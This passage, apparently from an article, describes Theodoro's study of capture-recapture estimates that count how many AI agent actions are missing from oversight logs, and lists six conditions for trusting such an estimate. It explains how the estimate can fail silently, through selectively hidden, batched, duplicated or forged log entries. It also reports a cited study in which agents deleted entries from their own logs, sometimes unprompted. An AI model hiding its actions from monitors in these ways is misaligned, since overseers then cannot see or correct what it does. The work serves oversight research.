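The second figure is probably too low. All the runs took place on one laptop, and most of the exclusions coincided with the machine going to sleep or running low on battery. Runs without an outage also failed while the battery was low, so the outages probably didn't cause the failures. Of the 23 excluded runs, 20 left a complete record, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of those. Including these 19 as successes would bring the figure to 288 out of 300. Theodoro did this calculation after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the planned ones.

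In seven of the eight failures, the interval ended one to five actions below the true count, and in the eighth it began nine above. The 277 runs together had 6,252 actions that no source recorded, and applying the formula to their combined counts gives an estimate of about 6,040.

A much simpler calculation, Chapman's version of the two-list formula, would have been nearly as good. It was just as accurate on average, but its ordinary interval contained the true count in only 250 of the 277 runs. Widening the interval for clustered losses made up most of the difference.

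### Two logs that fail together

The method failed when it had only the reports and the access logs, without the end state. Its interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, and its estimates were 54 actions too low on average.

The study's averages show why. Out of about 332 actions in a run, the reports contained about 269 and the access logs about 233, with about 225 in both. The two-list formula gives:

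269 × 233 / 225 ≈ 279

The two logs together held 277 different actions, so the estimate adds only two, although 55 were missing. The outage had removed the same actions from both logs, just as neither the newspapers nor the church reached the villages in the first capture-recapture example.

Theodoro deliberately shut down both relays together and warns against applying this result to logs that fail independently. But in another 51 runs, each relay had its own outage and one of the two programs also stopped permanently, and the interval calculated from the two logs alone still contained the true count in only nine. With only one outage per relay, the outages in a given run may overlap heavily or hardly at all, and a formula that relies on average behaviour does badly in both cases. When the end state was included, the interval contained the true count in 49 of the 51 runs.

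The main comparison was with a method that counts gaps in the call numbers. Each call had a number within its session, so Theodoro could count the missing numbers and add an allowance for calls lost at the end of a session.

| Method | Runs in which the interval held the true count (of 277) | Typical error (actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and end state | 269 | 3.9 |
| Gaps in the numbering | 34 | 14.3 |
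| Counting the different actions in all three sources | 2 | 22.0 |
| Reports and access logs only | 10 | 50.7 |

The capture-recapture estimate was closer to the truth than the gap count in 223 of the 277 runs. This comparison favored the estimate, because the gap count didn't use the end state, which holds most of the useful information. Theodoro later compared the estimate with the larger of the gap count and the number of different actions across all three sources. The estimate was still closer in 219 runs.

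### Failures that the output does not reveal

In the first four studies, live agents worked through queues of office or computer-maintenance tasks. Their logs were complete, and Theodoro simulated losses afterwards to test one kind of loss at a time. The three sources were the harness's log, a gateway's log and the end state. The estimator was a more flexible log-linear model than the one in the live study, and the target was again 90% coverage.

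The first two studies linked entries by what the action did. Suppose an agent restarts the same server twice, and one log has only the first restart while another has only the second. Linking by effect counts these as one action that both logs recorded, which overstates the overlap. On the office tasks, coverage was 94.0% with the planned set of simulated losses, above the target, but it averaged 89.3% over 30 new sets, just below the target. On the maintenance tasks, coverage was 40.1%. When entries were linked by exact identifiers instead, coverage was about 95% on both kinds of task.

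Exact identifiers help only if the entries are real. When 5% of the entries in all three logs were duplicates, coverage fell to 9.4%, and when 5% were forgeries, it fell to zero.

The third study gave the agent a tool that runs a script with many operations in one call, and the first model used it for 86% of its actions. The harness and the gateway logged each script as one entry that combined all its actions, like the summary events in the conflict data, and coverage fell to 75.9%. A second model used scripts for 97% of its actions, and its coverage fell to 20.0%. When Theodoro gave every scripted action its own entry, the first model's coverage recovered to 94.9%.

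The average interval did widen in these tests, from 39 actions to 334 for the first model and 4,781 for the second. An overseer might take that as a warning, but could not tell from the output that a channel was missing, because heavy ordinary losses also widen the interval. The estimator also reported missing actions in nearly every test, whether or not the agent had the script tool.

Even logs with an entry for every scripted action can fail if they lose a whole script's entries at once. In the fourth study, this reduced coverage to 46.9%, compared with 95.2% when the logs lost the same entries one at a time. Coverage falls because the number of entries lost varies much more when they are lost in blocks. Suppose a log loses, on average, a tenth of its 1,200 entries. The number lost will typically be within about 10 of 120 if entries are lost separately, but the typical deviation rises to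 36 if they are lost in blocks of 12. An interval designed for separate losses is then far too narrow.

After the four studies, Theodoro simulated losses in blocks of 12 consecutive actions, as in a short outage. Coverage was 56% on the office tasks. An interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide, later used in the live study, raised it to 95.2%. The wider interval did not help much when all three logs in a session had the same unusually high or low loss rate, and coverage stayed below 50%.

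The most worrying failure occurs when the logs are more likely to lose some actions than others. In further simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose more of the actions that the end state could not show. With 10% more loss of those actions, coverage fell to 64.7%, and with 20% more it fell to 18.7%, while the intervals hardly widened. With 80% more, coverage was back at 90.7%, but only because the average interval had grown to about 1,900 actions, which is visibly too wide to be useful. A mild bias in the losses is therefore harder to notice, because the intervals still look precise when they are wrong.

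Nobody can detect this from the output. If the telemetry had mostly lost actions that the agent later undid, 30 actions might be missing instead of ten. The three made-up counts could still be 190, 130 and 14, which would give the same estimate and interval.

Ordinary data losses often follow a similar pattern. Gupchup and colleagues describe a test in which a new design for Skype's satisfaction survey seemed to raise ratings by 8% because a bug kept poor ratings from reaching Microsoft. The difference disappeared after the company fixed the bug and repeated the test.

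Theodoro's live study had a similar pattern. The end state showed only 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session, because the agent had time to undo them, but 81% of those from the last fifth. However, the sessions' start times were spread over 100 seconds, so each outage hit the beginning of some sessions and the end of others. As a result, the end state showed almost the same share of the actions missing from the telemetry (59.6%) as of the rest (60.4%).

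An estimate from a single session could be badly wrong. Suppose an outage removes 50 actions from the first fifth of a session. The end state shows about 22 of them, but it shows about 65% of the actions in the rest of the session. Applying that 65% rate to the lost actions gives a total of about 34, so the estimate is that 12 actions are missing from both sources, when 28 are.

### Where a counter does better

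Theodoro also simulated a counter that numbers every action passing through the gateway. The overseer can read only the numbers on the entries that survive, not the counter itself. The table gives the interval coverage of both methods on the office tasks, with exact linkage. It uses different random losses from the figures above, so some numbers differ slightly.

| How the logs lose entries | Capture-recapture | Counter |
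|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| 20% more often for actions the end state can't show | 25.4% | 95.2% |
| In blocks of 12 | 57.4% | 0.0% |
| At a rate that all three logs share in each session | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| One at a time, and 5% of actions bypass the gateway | 92.6% | 0.2% |

When every action goes through the gateway and the losses are separate, the counter is the better choice. Its interval is narrower, and it doesn't matter whether the agent later undoes an action. But the counter misses actions that bypass the gateway, while capture-recapture can still find some of those in the end state. If the overseer can read the counter directly, its last number is the total of actions that passed through it, so no estimate is necessary.

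### Six conditions to check in advance

Because the estimate can fail without warning, the overseer has to decide whether to trust it by examining how the system works. Theodoro sets out six conditions:

1. The overseer has no trusted counter to read. If there is one that every action must pass, its number is better than any estimate.
2. Entries in different logs have exact identifiers in common. The harness or another program must assign them where the model can't change them.
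3. At least two logs itemise every channel, and neither loses a batch of entries as one. The reviewer has to list every route that an action can take, including scripts.
4. One source is of a different kind from the others, as the end state is. Two logs that travel through the same relay don't meet this condition.
5. The actions that the logs lose together are as likely as any others to appear in that different source. The reviewer should look for anything that makes the logs fail during a particular kind of work, or at a particular stage of it.
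6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

Theodoro wrote a program that does part of the review. It reads a description of the logs and checks, for example, that each group of actions has at least two sources and that these don't all arrive by one route. It can't detect errors in the description or a channel that someone forgot.

The fifth condition is the hardest to check because it is the identifying assumption. An overseer who doubts it can report a range, as Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues did for Kosovo. In half of the runs in the live study, the odds ratio θ that would have given exactly the right count was between 0.83 and 1.29 (1 means independence). Allowing θ to range from 1 to 1.5 produced an interval that contained the true count in 271 of the 277 runs and was about a quarter wider than the main one. But Theodoro chose that range after seeing the results. An operator could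 find a suitable range by repeating the experiment on its own system, if it can keep a full ledger during the test.

The first and fourth conditions may also be hard to meet together. To read the end state, an overseer needs access to every database and outbox the agent can change, and many of these systems keep their own history. In the live study, the central service had a complete ledger, but Theodoro assumed the overseer could not read it. The method is therefore most useful where the overseer can see what a system contains now but not the changes that led to it.

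### From one laptop to a real deployment

The live result comes from one test system, in runs of about two minutes with one outage each. The programs replayed old sessions on a fixed schedule, so they could not react to a lost reply as an agent might. Theodoro also chose the estimator after trial runs on the same system. In one run with no outage, where the logs were complete, the estimator returned no estimate. Theodoro calls this a defect and has since corrected it.

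The 277 runs also provide less evidence than 277 independent tests would. Theodoro recorded three sets of 72 sessions, and each run used 24 sessions from one set, so two runs from the same set shared eight sessions on average. One unusual session could therefore make the interval miss in many runs. The result would still meet the 90% target if the runs were equivalent to at least 68 independent ones. Theodoro's best estimate is about 95, but the true figure could be as low as 37. A new study in which no two runs share a session would settle whether the target is met.

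No agent in the live study tried to hide its actions. Theodoro asked an agent to undercount in some earlier runs, but describes this as a weak test. Theodoro also cites a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues in which agents deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes without being asked. An agent that hides actions chooses which ones to hide, so the chance that an entry is missing would depend on the action, as it did in the simulations where coverage fell to 18.7% and the intervals hardly changed.
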